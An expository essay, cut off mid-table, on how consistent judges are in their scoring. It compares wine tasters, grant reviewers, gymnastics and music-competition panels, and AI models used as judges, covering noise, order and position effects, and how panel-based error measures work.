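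The Australian figures look better than the Californian ones partly because the Australian test used two glasses of the same wine and the Californian test used three, which are harder to score alike. Suppose a judge puts a wine in its usual category 60% of the time and in the categories just above and just below it 20% of the time each. The judge will put two glasses in the same category 44% of the time but three glasses only 23% of the time, and so would look about twice as consistent in Australia as in California.

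Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four tastings with hidden repeats and compared the judges with chance. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency and two thirds within two ranks. For a rough comparison, someone who ranks ten glasses at random puts two particular glasses next to each other 20% of the time and at most two places apart 38%. Bodington concludes that the judges did better than chance but that a rating is one draw from a range of ratings the judge might have given. It is therefore a mistake for researchers to treat a rating as a fixed property of the wine.

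### Fatigue, tasting order and near-identical wines

One could argue that a test with thirty wines measures the judges' stamina. According to an InDaily column, scatter increases significantly with the number of wines in a sitting, but the column gives no data. Fatigue could also make scores more consistent, because a judge who can no longer taste much difference may give every wine an 85. The scores would then no longer distinguish between the wines. An experimenter could test the effect of fatigue by hiding repeats both early and late in the flight.

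Tasting order is a stronger objection. Bodington (2023) points out that State Fair judges score each wine before they taste the next, so they cannot go back and compare. Some judges admit they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter, stronger ones, because it is refreshing. If one of three identical glasses follows such a run, a judge may score it higher than the other two, and might give it the same high score again in the same position. A repeat test would count this order effect as inconsistency, because the three glasses follow different wines. The wine can also change, since alcohol and other compounds evaporate from an open glass and its temperature shifts.

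These objections weaken the State Fair results as evidence that wine experts lack skill, because the same people might do better with only six wines and water to drink. For entrants, though, fatigue and tasting order are part of the competition's unreliability, because either can cost a winery its medal.

Judges look even worse when the wines in a flight are very similar and the experimenter uses ranks. If the scores of ten wines span only two points, changing one score by a point may move that wine up or down five places. In a flight of very different wines, the same change might not move it at all. Bodington acknowledges in a 2017 study that the results depend on the judges' abilities, the tasting procedure and how far the repeated wine differs from the others. Using scores avoids part of this problem, and *Wine stars and bars* (2025) notes that converting scores to ranks discards information.

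Judges can also be tested without hidden repeats. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) calculated how strongly each judge's ratings correlated with those of the others, using the ordinary ratings that 54 judges gave 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most correlations were strong, but the ratings of about 10% of the judges were indistinguishable from random numbers. This method avoids disturbing the competition with test glasses, but it cannot distinguish a judge who is guessing from one with consistent but unusual taste.

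Judgments vary in other fields as well as in wine. Bodington's 2023 list includes many researchers who found that a judge's rating of a wine varies, among them Robert Ashton, who compared wine judges with other professions in 2012. It also includes a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein about doctors' diagnoses, fingerprint identification and criminal sentencing, where the amount of variation likewise differs from one case to another.

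### Grant reviewers two weeks later

Repeat tests are harder with grant applications, because a reviewer who has spent an afternoon on one will remember it. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, found no earlier report of test-retest reliability in grant review. They recruited 605 experienced reviewers, who had sat on about ten panels each in the previous five years. The reviewers scored short mock assessments, of the kind a lead reviewer writes for the US National Institutes of Health, which summarised a project and its strengths and weaknesses. They gave an overall score from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and separate scores for significance, innovation, investigator, scientific approach and research environment.

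Every reviewer scored one assessment of an outstanding project without weaknesses, and one of a project with a risky approach, a risky investigator or both. Two weeks later, Schmaling and Gallo invited 186 of them to "a similar study" that used the same two assessments, and 83 completed it. The second form offered only the rating adjectives, without the numbers, to make the earlier scores harder to recall.

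Averaged over the six scores, test-retest reliability was highest for the outstanding project, which hardly anyone would turn down. It was 0.52 for that project, 0.31 with a risky approach, 0.33 with a risky investigator and 0.47 with both. A reliability of 1 would mean that the scores did not change.

These coefficients are easy to misread. Because all the reviewers scored the same text, quality did not vary, and the coefficient compares lasting differences between reviewers with the total spread of their scores. It can be low because reviewers changed their minds, or because they all gave nearly the same score and left little lasting difference to detect. The noise itself is approximately

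noise = spread of scores × √(1 − reliability)

Applied to the overall score, with the spread taken from the full group of reviewers, the formula gives the following estimates.

| Project | Test-retest reliability | Spread of scores | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weaknesses | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Risky investigator | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Risky approach and investigator | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
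| Risky approach | 0.00 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The project with two weaknesses has the highest reliability in the table, even though its scores were noisier than the outstanding project's, because reviewers differed more about it. Every project with a weakness had noisier scores than the outstanding one. The estimate for the risky approach is the least certain because only 26 people scored that text twice, and a coefficient based on so few people can easily be wrong by several tenths.

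Schmaling and Gallo suggest that reviewers remember weaknesses better than strengths and so score them more consistently. Their figures support this only in part. When both the approach and the investigator were risky, reliability for the investigator score was 0.71, compared with 0.51 for the outstanding project. But when only the approach was risky, reliability for the approach score was 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the outstanding project.

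The flawed projects still received favourable overall scores, most commonly 2 ("outstanding"), 3 ("excellent") and 5 ("good"). This may explain why the reviewers seem to be the opposite of Hodgson's wine judges, who were most consistent about what they disliked. Both results would make sense if judges are least consistent in the middle of the scale, where an item has real merits and faults and the verdict depends on which ones the judge happens to weigh more heavily that day. Funding decisions near the cut-off often concern such projects.

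The experiment probably understates the noise in real reviewing. A reviewer who reads a full application has to find its weaknesses before weighing them, and may find different ones on another day. In this experiment, the reviewers read text that already identified the weaknesses. On the other hand, they worked alone, while a real panel discusses each application before its members score it.

### Two identical answers

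AI judges don't tire, and they don't remember an earlier verdict if each request starts afresh, so experimenters can repeat an item without disguising it, even within one prompt. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges two identical answers and asked which was better, with a tie allowed. Any verdict other than a tie was an error. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

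In the first version of the study, from June 2026, each judge compared 120 pairs. A third of the pairs were empty, a third contained only blank space and a third contained identical real answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, preferred one of the two in 67% of cases. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, always called a tie. The empty and blank pairs reused the same prompts, so the effective sample is smaller than 120.

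Usami and colleagues then reworded the answers without changing which required points they covered. The 14B model, which had been perfect on identical text, now preferred one of two equally complete answers 99% of the time, and the 32B model did so 26% of the time. Better wording can be a merit, but these judges were asked to compare content. A judge can therefore pass the identical-answers test by detecting a copy and still report differences in quality where there are none.

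A stricter prompt, which told the 32B model to call a tie when answers differed only in wording or style, stopped this entirely but made the judge worse at detecting small differences in completeness. Usami and colleagues had written answers that covered from none to all five of a task's required points, so they knew which answer in each pair was more complete. When the better answer covered one more point, the model picked it 94% of the time under the original prompt. Under the strict prompt it did so 50% of the time and called a tie in the rest. With the strict prompt it never picked the worse answer, and it still picked the better one whenever the gap was five points. Measuring only false preferences would not have revealed the missed one-point differences.

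The later version of the paper repeats this on more natural material, 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a public collection of answers with labels for the better ones. Two judges, a Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3.6 model, saw the better answer paired with its own copy, and also with a worse answer in both orders. Each did so under a neutral prompt and a strict one. Neither judge preferred a copy under either prompt. With no errors in 102 trials, the highest error rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

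(1 − p)¹⁰² = 0.05

which gives p = 2.9%. On the pairs with a real difference, the judges' scores for usefulness were 0.82 and 0.87 under the neutral prompt, and both passed the standard that Usami and colleagues had set in advance. Under the strict prompt they were 0.59 and 0.79, and both failed. So two judges that were flawless on identical answers were not good enough at telling different answers apart.

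An overall pass can also hide a low score in one field. In a larger run on 485 tasks, a judge met the standard on both tests, but its strict-prompt score on tasks about following precise instructions was only 0.377. The average would have misled a developer who used the judge mainly for such tasks.

AI judges can also be influenced by other items they see, somewhat as the wine judge is by neighbouring glasses. In another experiment, judges compared two computer programs with or without a third that could not win. When the two programs were equally correct, a Qwen3.8 model with the neutral prompt always called a tie if it saw only those two, but did so 86% of the time if it also saw a faulty third. When one of the two was faulty, adding a correct third program raised the model's success rate from 92% to 98%, perhaps because the model had another correct example to compare them with. A second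 model, gpt-oss, gave the same verdicts either way. The experiment had only 32 tasks, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Randomness settings and the constant judge

A language model writes a verdict by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. When there are two possible verdicts, A and B, the rule is

odds of A at temperature T = (odds of A at temperature 1)^(1/T)

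Suppose a judge model has a 60% probability of choosing A at temperature 1. Lower temperatures raise that probability, and at 0 the model takes the more probable verdict, A.

| Temperature | Chance of choosing A | Chance that two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 97% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but it doesn't make the judge better at telling A from B. Usami and colleagues used temperature 0, and when they reran one set of comparisons in a different order, all 816 valid verdicts were the same. Such agreement helps anyone who needs to reproduce a result, but it doesn't show how close the calls were, and a slight change in the prompt might reverse many of them. In the scoring model, part of the judge's noise has become a fixed quirk that looks like personal taste. Repeating a comparison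 at temperature 1 would show more about how close it was, because a split of roughly 60 to 40 would indicate a close call.

A judge that gives every item the same score is perfectly consistent but worthless. A wine judge who gave every wine a silver medal would have been among the most consistent 10% in Hodgson's study, and an AI judge that always declared a tie would pass the identical-answers test without reading the answers.

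A repeat test therefore needs items of clearly different quality as well as identical ones. Gawell and Godden used the two kinds of variation that the CWS index compares to check whether their tasters were consistent only because they kept their scores within a narrow range. They found that most tasters gave different wines widely different scores and still repeated those scores reasonably well.

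### Experience without a comparison group

None of these studies compares generalists with specialists. The State Fair compared expert wine judges only with themselves, not with a group of broader or narrower competence. Of the Australian tasters, 75% were winemakers, 14% wine traders, 8% researchers and 3% journalists. A winemaker may know a few styles intimately while a trader has tasted many, but the results aren't broken down by occupation. Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers came from many branches of science and all read about the same basic research, but the analysis doesn't compare those who worked in that field with those who didn't. Usami and colleagues did not fine-tune any of their AI judges.

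The wine studies give a reason not to assume that specialists would be more consistent. Few judges passed Hodgson and Cao's test of how consistently a judge gives the same wine the same award, and many of those who failed had extensive professional experience in the wine industry. However, experience is not the same as specialisation, and the test does not measure most of what a professional knows about wine.

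Gawell and Godden's study of red and white wines comes closest to comparing fields. The same tasters scored reds more consistently than whites, although they were familiar with both, so one judge's noise can differ between neighbouring categories. A direct test would have white-wine specialists and generalists score the same hidden duplicates, with reds and whites in separate flights. If specialisation reduces noise, the specialists should be more consistent than the generalists only on the whites.

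## Order experiments, in which only the sequence changes

In the State Fair's repeat tests, any influence of the neighbouring wines counted as noise. An order experiment isolates that influence by changing only the sequence.

The most direct order experiment is to hold the same contest in two orders. John Scheer, a University of Nebraska professor, did this at the 1973 Big Eight gymnastics meet, according to *Why Gymnastics Judges Will Never Get a Perfect "10"* (Journal of Young Investigators, 2017). He created two versions of the meet, switching each team's first and fourth competitors. Gymnasts scored significantly higher when they competed fourth, even though the judges were nationally certified. Don Peters, the head coach at the 1984 Olympics, explains in the same article that judges hold back points from the first gymnast in case someone better comes later.

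### Running orders decided by lot

Researchers can rarely rearrange a competition, but many organisers draw lots for the running order, which creates a natural experiment. Over many contests, the lottery spreads strong and weak performers evenly across the positions, so if those who perform last still score higher on average than those who perform first, the position itself must be the cause.

Comparing the scores of early and late performers shows very little about the effect of order unless the order is random. Unkelbach and Memmert (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, point out that gymnastics coaches arrange their teams by talent, with the best performer last, so late gymnasts would score higher even with perfect judges.

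The Queen Elisabeth competition in Belgium, which attracts about 85 pianists or 40 violinists, assigns playing order at random. In *The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition*, Flôres and Ginsburgh (1996) found that the final ranking was related to the day a musician played, especially in the piano contests. Musicians who appeared first were less likely to get a top rank, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. Later studies of the same contest also found that pianists who played later in the final week ranked higher, but these studies add less than studies of other contests would because they draw on the same institution and its history.

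Ginsburgh and van Ours, in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the lottery to answer a further question. Pianists with high scores go on to have better careers, either because the score helps them or because they are better pianists. The order of play in eleven consecutive competitions was unrelated to ability but did affect the results, so it can separate the two explanations:

effect of one place in the ranking = difference in later success between late and early players / difference in their average rank

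For example, if late players finish two places higher and go on to make one more recording, each place is worth half a recording. This calculation works only if the order of play affects a career through the ranking alone.

In *Save the last dance for me*, Bruine de Bruin (2005) found that ratings rose with position in the Eurovision Song Contest and in the World and European figure skating championships. Dean, in *Important Eurovision research*, quotes a press report that the last act at Eurovision had a 13% chance of winning between 1957 and 2003, and the first act 6%. Over 47 contests, that is about six wins against three, a difference that could easily be luck. The rise in ratings is better evidence because it uses every act in every contest. In figure skating, an early advantage can carry over because skaters who score better in the first round skate later in the second.

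The effect is less consistent in gymnastics. In *Order Effects in Elite Gymnastics*, Joustra, Koning and Krumer (2021) collected 862 men's and 572 women's routines from the finals of 18 major tournaments between 2009 and 2017. Eight gymnasts usually compete in each final, in an order decided by lot. They checked whether the order was random by comparing it with the ranking in the qualifying round. The average correlation was zero, and 95.5% of the correlations fell inside the range expected to contain 95% of them if the order were random.

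A gymnast's score has one part for difficulty, which depends mainly on the elements in the routine, and one for execution, from which judges deduct points for errors. Joustra and colleagues analysed the execution score because it leaves more room for opinion. Among women, each later position in the performing order added between 0.01 and 0.03 points on average, or 0.07 to 0.21 points from first to last. The effect is modest, since women's execution scores on the beam typically vary by 0.6 or 0.7 points, but smaller differences can decide medals. At the 2012 Olympics, Catalina Ponor, who performed second, and Aly Raisman, who performed last, tied for third on the beam, and Raisman won the bronze because her execution score was higher.

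Position made no difference among men. Judges of women's gymnastics also assess artistry, such as how well a floor routine fits its music. This may give the order more influence, but the data are not sufficient to test that explanation.

### Better judging conditions or better performances

Drawing lots for the order of performance can show that position affects scores, but not that the judges cause the effect. Bruine de Bruin acknowledges in Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First* that the performers may cause it. A gymnast who goes last knows what score she has to beat, and Joustra and colleagues suggest that women may use this information, while men lose as much from the pressure as they gain from the information.

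One way to rule out performers as the cause of an order effect is to study how judges rate finished work. In the technical challenge of *The Great British Bake Off*, a television baking contest, expert judges taste the dishes without knowing who made them. *Serial Position Bias Among Experts* (Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego, 2025) found that the judges favoured the first dish they tasted, as did judges in other English-language versions of the show. If the order of the dishes is unrelated to their quality, the bakers cannot have caused this, because the dishes were finished before the tasting began. In music and skating the bias favours later performers, so going later is not an advantage in every contest. Food may differ because judges taste the first dish with a fresh palate.

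In laboratory experiments, researchers can show judges the same performance at different positions in the sequence. *Judging the Judges* (Mercier and Heiniger, 2018) cites gymnastics experiments like this in which a competitor got better marks when appearing last than when appearing first. So at least some of the order effect probably comes from the judges.

Mercier and Heiniger consider biases in gymnastics reasonably small, partly because the sport combines the marks of several judges. Combining marks helps when one judge favours a compatriot, but it doesn't help against an order effect, because the whole panel watches the gymnasts in the same sequence. Training may not help much either, since nearly all international gymnastics judges are former gymnasts and the women's results therefore come from specialists. It is unclear whether generalists would be more or less sensitive to order,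 because none of these contests had a comparable panel of them.

### Memory, drifting standards and calibration

Faulty memory can't fully explain why later performances get higher marks. Judges who give all their marks at the end of a contest may remember the last performances best, but an order effect caused by memory should disappear when judges mark each performance immediately. Eurovision has used both procedures, and Bruine de Bruin found a similar rise in ratings under each. Skating judges, who mark after every performance, also gave higher marks to later performers.

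A second possibility is that judges become more lenient as the contest goes on. In the scoring model, leniency rises with position, so every late performer benefits, whether good or bad.

Unkelbach and Memmert propose instead that judges have to calibrate their scale, because at the start they don't know how good or bad the later performances will be. Fasold (2015), in *A theory based intervention*, gives the example of a judge who must sort three performances into good, average and poor. If the judge calls the first one good and the next is much better, both end up in the same category. Judges avoid this problem by giving scores near the middle of the scale until they have seen more performances.

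Calibration changes how steeply a judge's scores rise with quality. Suppose a judge marks out of 10 and begins by halving every distance from 5. A performance that deserves a 9 gets a 7 if it is judged first, and one that deserves a 2 gets a 3.5. Later in the contest, they would get a 9 and a 2. Going early therefore hurts strong performers and helps weak ones. Early marks are also closer together, which makes them more vulnerable to noise.

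Drift and calibration would affect weak performers' marks differently, but the major finals contain few weak performers. When everyone deserves a high mark, calibration makes the average mark rise with position, as drift does. A preliminary round with a random order and a wide range of ability would be a better test. If weak performers received higher marks by going early, that would favour calibration over drift.

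The theories also imply different remedies. Judges who drift need reminders of the standard throughout the competition, whereas judges who have to calibrate could watch a few sample performances before the first competitor.

### The influence of the previous performance

A performer's marks may depend on the previous performance as well as on the performer's position in the sequence. The Conversation's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* describes two ways the previous performance can affect marks. In assimilation, a high score raises the next score and a low score lowers it. In a contrast effect, an excellent performance makes the next one look worse.

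Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, found that gymnasts at the 2004 Olympics tended to receive more generous marks if the previous gymnast had done well, an effect called assimilation. Their laboratory tests with students and gymnastics judges indicated that judges who look for similarities between two performers tend to assimilate their scores, while those who look for differences tend to contrast them.

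The order of performance in the Olympic data was not random, a weakness that Damisch and colleagues acknowledged. If a strong team performs as a group and a weak team follows, most high scores will follow high scores and most low scores will follow low ones, even if no routine affects how the judges score the next. Joustra and colleagues found no relationship between a gymnast's execution score and the previous gymnast's in the randomly ordered finals they studied, among either men or women.

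This is evidence against a general tendency to assimilate in elite gymnastics, but weaker evidence against the laboratory results. If judges assimilate similar gymnasts and contrast dissimilar ones, the two effects could cancel out in the average. *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores* reports contrast at the 2012 and 2016 Games, where divers scored higher when they followed a poor performance and lower when they followed a good one. Judges in this event must look for differences between two partners, which may lead them to look for differences between pairs as well.

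### Swapping the two answers

Order experiments are much easier with AI judges. A researcher can show a judge the same two answers twice, once in each order. The researcher does not need to randomize the order, because each pair serves as its own comparison and the answers themselves stay the same.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes did this on a large scale in their audit of June 2026, part of which came up earlier. Norman and colleagues tested 21 general-purpose models from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They used three public collections of paired answers:

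- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with the preferences of human experts, who could call a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 harder pairs from fields such as mathematics and coding, with labels based on objective correctness.
- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is the accepted choice and the other is not.

For 17 of the judges, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times on the first two collections and swapped the order of the answers. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose verdict changes after the swap. Position bias is a net preference for the first or second answer. The table shows results for six of the judges.

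| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.077 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 0.013 | 0.137 | 0.196 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.020 |

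Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability of all the judges and also the largest position bias. Repeating the same prompt almost never changed its verdict, but swapping the answers changed it 19% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder form of the same pattern. A developer who ran only a repeat test would have ranked these two above every other judge.

GPT-5.4-mini's results show why position bias and flip rate are both useful. It had almost no net position bias but flipped on 14% of pairs, so its flips must have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Some flips were probably ordinary noise, since it also changed some verdicts when the order stayed the same.

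The paper defines bias as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first answer, but the published figures appear to be on a different scale. When an answer wins in both orders, it wins once from each position, so only flipped pairs can move that share away from 50%. Unless the judge calls many ties, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate. For Qwen 3 8B, half the flip rate is about 0.095, but the reported bias is 0.192. The figures make more sense as the gap between the first answer's share of verdicts and the second's, which is twice as large. On that reading, nearly all of Qwen's flips favoured the same position. Qwen's bias on the paper's scale would be about 0.096, just below the threshold of 0.10 for severe bias, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's would be about 0.06, well below it. But the threshold is arbitrary, and reversing 19% of verdicts after a swap is still a serious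 fault in a judge.

Harder pairs made most judges more sensitive to order. The median flip rate rose from 0.09 on MT-Bench to 0.17 on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B's more than tripled. The scoring model predicts this, because a small push towards one position changes the verdict only when the judge sees little difference between the answers. However, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on JudgeBench, as did GPT-5.4 and Minimax M2.7 by a small margin. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro also agreed with over 95% of the JudgeBench labels that were not ties, so they evidently saw clear differences between the answers. A pair can be hard for one judge because it requires knowledge that another judge has.

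The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, though two Gemini models kept a small reasoning allowance. They had predicted that three models designed to reason would show a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Because reasoning was suppressed, this result is weak evidence about whether reasoning before a verdict reduces position bias.

### Missing ties and a low kappa

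The audit also reports that raw agreement with the human labels on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 percentage points. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, and note that a judge with 85% agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. With three balanced verdicts (A, B or a tie), they put chance agreement at about one third. But the formula then gives

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78

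so the correction for chance accounts for only about 7 points of the gap.

Ties probably explain most of the rest. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that the human experts called a tie, while the paper discusses kappa in terms of all three verdicts. Suppose the experts call a tie on 20% of pairs and the AI judge never does. If the judge agrees with them on 85% of the other pairs, it agrees on 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% of all pairs. If A and B are equally common in both sets of verdicts, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%, and kappa is

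κ = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

This is almost exactly the reported value. The 20% is an assumption, but results on RewardBench, which has no ties, support the explanation. The average gap there is only about 10 points. The best judge on RewardBench agreed with 95.6% of the labels, which implies a kappa of 0.91 if chance agreement is 50%, close to the reported 0.90.

So a low kappa on MT-Bench may reflect a judge calling too few ties more than an inability to pick the better answer. Calling too few ties is still a fault, as the tests with identical answers showed, but a developer would fix it differently, perhaps with clearer instructions about when to call a tie.

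The audit's comparison of easy and hard collections does not depend on this question. All 21 judges had similar kappas on MT-Bench, between 0.38 and 0.51, but on JudgeBench they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, where it agreed with only 66% of the labels and guessing would match about half. A developer who chose a judge by its results on MT-Bench, the easier collection, could therefore end up with one that is poor at telling good answers from bad ones when the question requires knowledge.

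### Close calls and a human comparison

JudgeBench is difficult mainly because of its questions, while *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes cases difficult by using similar answers. Its test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard version, one capable model wrote all six. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders, which gives 19,500 verdicts.

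The main measure is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts differ, including changes from a win to a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 models, changed its verdict on 7% of the easy pairs and 25% of the hard ones. GPT-5-Chat did so on 14% and 44%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 22% and 57%.

These figures combine position bias with noise, because a nearly undecided judge might change its verdict even without a swap. But with three possible verdicts, noise alone can make a judge contradict itself on at most two thirds of pairs, and it reaches that rate only if it picks each verdict equally often. In a preliminary check on 1,120 pairs, an older Llama model contradicted itself on 76%, so order must have influenced it.

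The models' consistency varied by field. On the hard pairs, GPT-5-Chat contradicted itself on 29% of mathematics questions but 57% of questions about following precise instructions. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, with 65% for mathematics and 50% for instructions. If the difference arose only because one field had closer pairs, both models should have contradicted themselves more often in that field. A general-purpose judge can therefore have stronger and weaker fields, much as a human generalist does.

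Feng and colleagues attribute part of the inconsistency to judges changing their criteria from one pair to the next. When a model wrote a rubric for each question and then applied it to every pair, contradictions fell by 16%. More reasoning also improved consistency slightly, and five of six fine-tuned judges were more consistent than the models they were fine-tuned from.

To compare AI judges with people, Feng and colleagues recruited 20 graduate-level annotators for a sample of 50 questions. They gave the two orders of each pair to different people so that nobody would remember an earlier verdict. The human verdicts conflicted on 14.5% of the easy pairs and 33.2% of the hard ones. These rates can't be compared directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro's lower ones, because they include ordinary disagreement between two people, while the AI figure compares one judge with itself. The researchers cite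 two earlier studies in which people agreed with one another on only 63% and 66% of comparisons. At those rates, people unaffected by order would still conflict on 34% to 37% of pairs, so the human result is not evidence of an order effect. A fair test would give both orders to the same person several weeks apart.

### Position bias and an eye for design

Removing position bias doesn't necessarily make a judge better at choosing. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked two groups of five professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. They judged nine criteria, including typography and colour harmony. Six general-purpose models that accept images then judged the same 4,320 pairs in both orders, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the designers' majority choices. A consistent verdict earned 1 if it matched the majority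 and 0 if it did not, and a verdict that followed position earned one half:

accuracy = ½ × share decided by position + share consistent × accuracy when consistent

| Judge | Share decided by position | Accuracy when consistent | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 78% | 63% | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68% | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 46% | 57% | 54% |

The larger models relied much less on position but were hardly any more accurate overall. Guessing would have scored 50%. Across the six models, those with more position bias agreed with the designers more often when their verdicts were consistent. Zhu and colleagues call this a trade-off between position bias and perception of content.

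Much of the apparent trade-off could come from selection. A judge with a strong preference for the first image chooses the second only when it looks much better, so its verdicts are consistent only on pairs where it sees a large difference. Suppose two hypothetical judges perceive quality equally well, with noise whose standard deviation is five times the quality gap between the images. The unbiased judge is consistent on every pair and right on 58% of them. The biased judge chooses the first image unless the second looks better by more than one standard deviation of the noise. It is consistent on only 33% of pairs and right on 65% of those, but its overall accuracy is 55%.

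The same rule, applied to the published figures, implies that Qwen3-VL-4B would be right about 56% of the time without position bias, and the 32B model about 54%. Most of the difference between 63% and 57% therefore disappears, but the larger model still does no better than the smaller one.

The effect of position also depended on the criterion. Position determined 90% of Qwen3-VL-4B's verdicts on colour harmony but 53% of those on overall preference in the same group. Designers also agreed least about colour harmony. The five designers split three to two on nearly half of all pairs, so many of these cases were hard because the experts disagreed.

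Zhu and colleagues also tested three specialised programs that score each image separately, which rules out position bias. The three agreed with the designers on only 50% to 54% of pairs, about the same as the general-purpose models. One of them was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, but these were mostly photographic. A small model trained directly on the designers' choices agreed on 61%, compared with 74% for a typical designer.

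## Panel records, in which several judges score the same item

When a sport records each judge's mark separately, researchers can compare each judge with colleagues who watched the same performance. Mercier and Heiniger did this for gymnastics, using 118,344 marks that international judges gave to 18,461 performances at 21 competitions between 2013 and 2016, including the Rio Olympics. A panel usually had four or five ordinary judges and, except in trampoline, often had two "reference judges" hand-picked by the sport's federation, the FIG.

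Measuring a judge's error requires a correct mark for each routine. The FIG had reviewed only some routines on video, and could not say under what conditions the reviewers had reached their marks. Mercier and Heiniger therefore used the panel's median, or middle mark, as a stand-in for the correct mark, and counted the difference between a judge's mark and the median as error.

These errors shrink as the routines get better. A companion study, *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle* (Heiniger and Mercier, 2018), gives the standard deviation of the errors at six levels of men's artistic gymnastics. The last column shows this standard deviation divided by the points the panel deducted.

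| Median mark | Usual error | Error as a share of the deductions |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.31 | 10% |
| 7.5 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 8.0 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 8.5 | 0.20 | 13% |
| 9.0 | 0.15 | 15% |
| 9.5 | 0.09 | 18% |

Judges are most accurate on the best routines, probably because those routines contain few faults to disagree about. Their errors on these routines are larger relative to the size of the deductions, but ranking gymnasts depends on the error in points. If two routines differ by 0.1 points, a single judge with these errors would put the better one first about 78% of the time when scores are near 9.5, but only 59% of the time when they are near 7.0.

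It would be unfair to compare a judge of an Olympic final with a judge of a weak qualifying round by their raw errors, so the study scales them:

marking score for one routine = (judge's mark − median mark) / usual error at that level

A judge's overall score is the square root of the average of the squared scores for their individual marks, where 0 is perfect and 1 is typical. A mark that is 0.15 too high gets a score of 1 on a routine worth 9.0, but only about 0.5 on one worth 7.0.

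Judges disagreed more about pommel horse than about vault or floor. The FIG thinks it highly unlikely that pommel horse has worse judges, but the marks alone cannot rule this out, because an apparatus that is harder to judge and a weaker group of judges would both produce more disagreement. Mercier and Heiniger estimated the usual error for each apparatus separately, so a typical judge scores about 1 on every apparatus. This is fair if some apparatus are harder to judge than others, but it would hide a group of judges who were all poor.

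Judges can also be scored by whether they rank gymnasts in the right order. In simulations based on the men's floor final in Rio, such scores either duplicated the marking score or penalized good judges for an unlucky error in marking gymnasts near the podium. The FIG dropped ranking scores. It also insists that a judge who gets the order right but is always too generous is not a good judge, because he or she is misapplying the rules.

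### Errors that the median hides

Suppose a routine deserves 8.7, but four of five judges miss a fault worth 0.3 and give it 9.0. The fifth sees the fault and gives 8.7. Measured against the panel's median of 9.0, the four who missed the fault have no error, while the one who was right has an error of 0.3, twice the usual size. A specialist on a panel of generalists could be in this position whenever specialist knowledge matters.

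A bias shared by the whole panel is invisible for the same reason. Mercier and Heiniger cite research on figure skating in which judges overestimated athletes with a good reputation. If gymnastics judges all expect a champion to score about 9.5, they will agree closely, and their agreement will look like accuracy. This method could also miss the order effects in gymnastics in the same way.

When reference judges agree with each other but their average differs enough from the ordinary panel's, their average makes up half of the final execution score. Yet their marking scores in artistic gymnastics were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary judges, and in other disciplines they were no better or even worse. Mercier and Heiniger recommended that the FIG stop giving reference judges more power. But ordinary judges usually outnumber reference judges on a panel, so the median mostly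 reflects ordinary opinion, and reference judges who noticed faults that the others missed would get worse marking scores. The finding shows that reference judges don't agree with the panel any better than its other members do, which still leaves the FIG without evidence for giving them more power.

### Extra points for compatriots

A bias that only some judges have is easier to detect, because the rest of the panel provides a comparison. Heiniger and Mercier examined whether judges favoured gymnasts from their own country. They first subtracted each judge's general leniency, then estimated the average bonus for compatriots as a multiple of the usual error.

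| Discipline | Bonus, all gymnasts | Bonus, top eight finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 | 0.55 |
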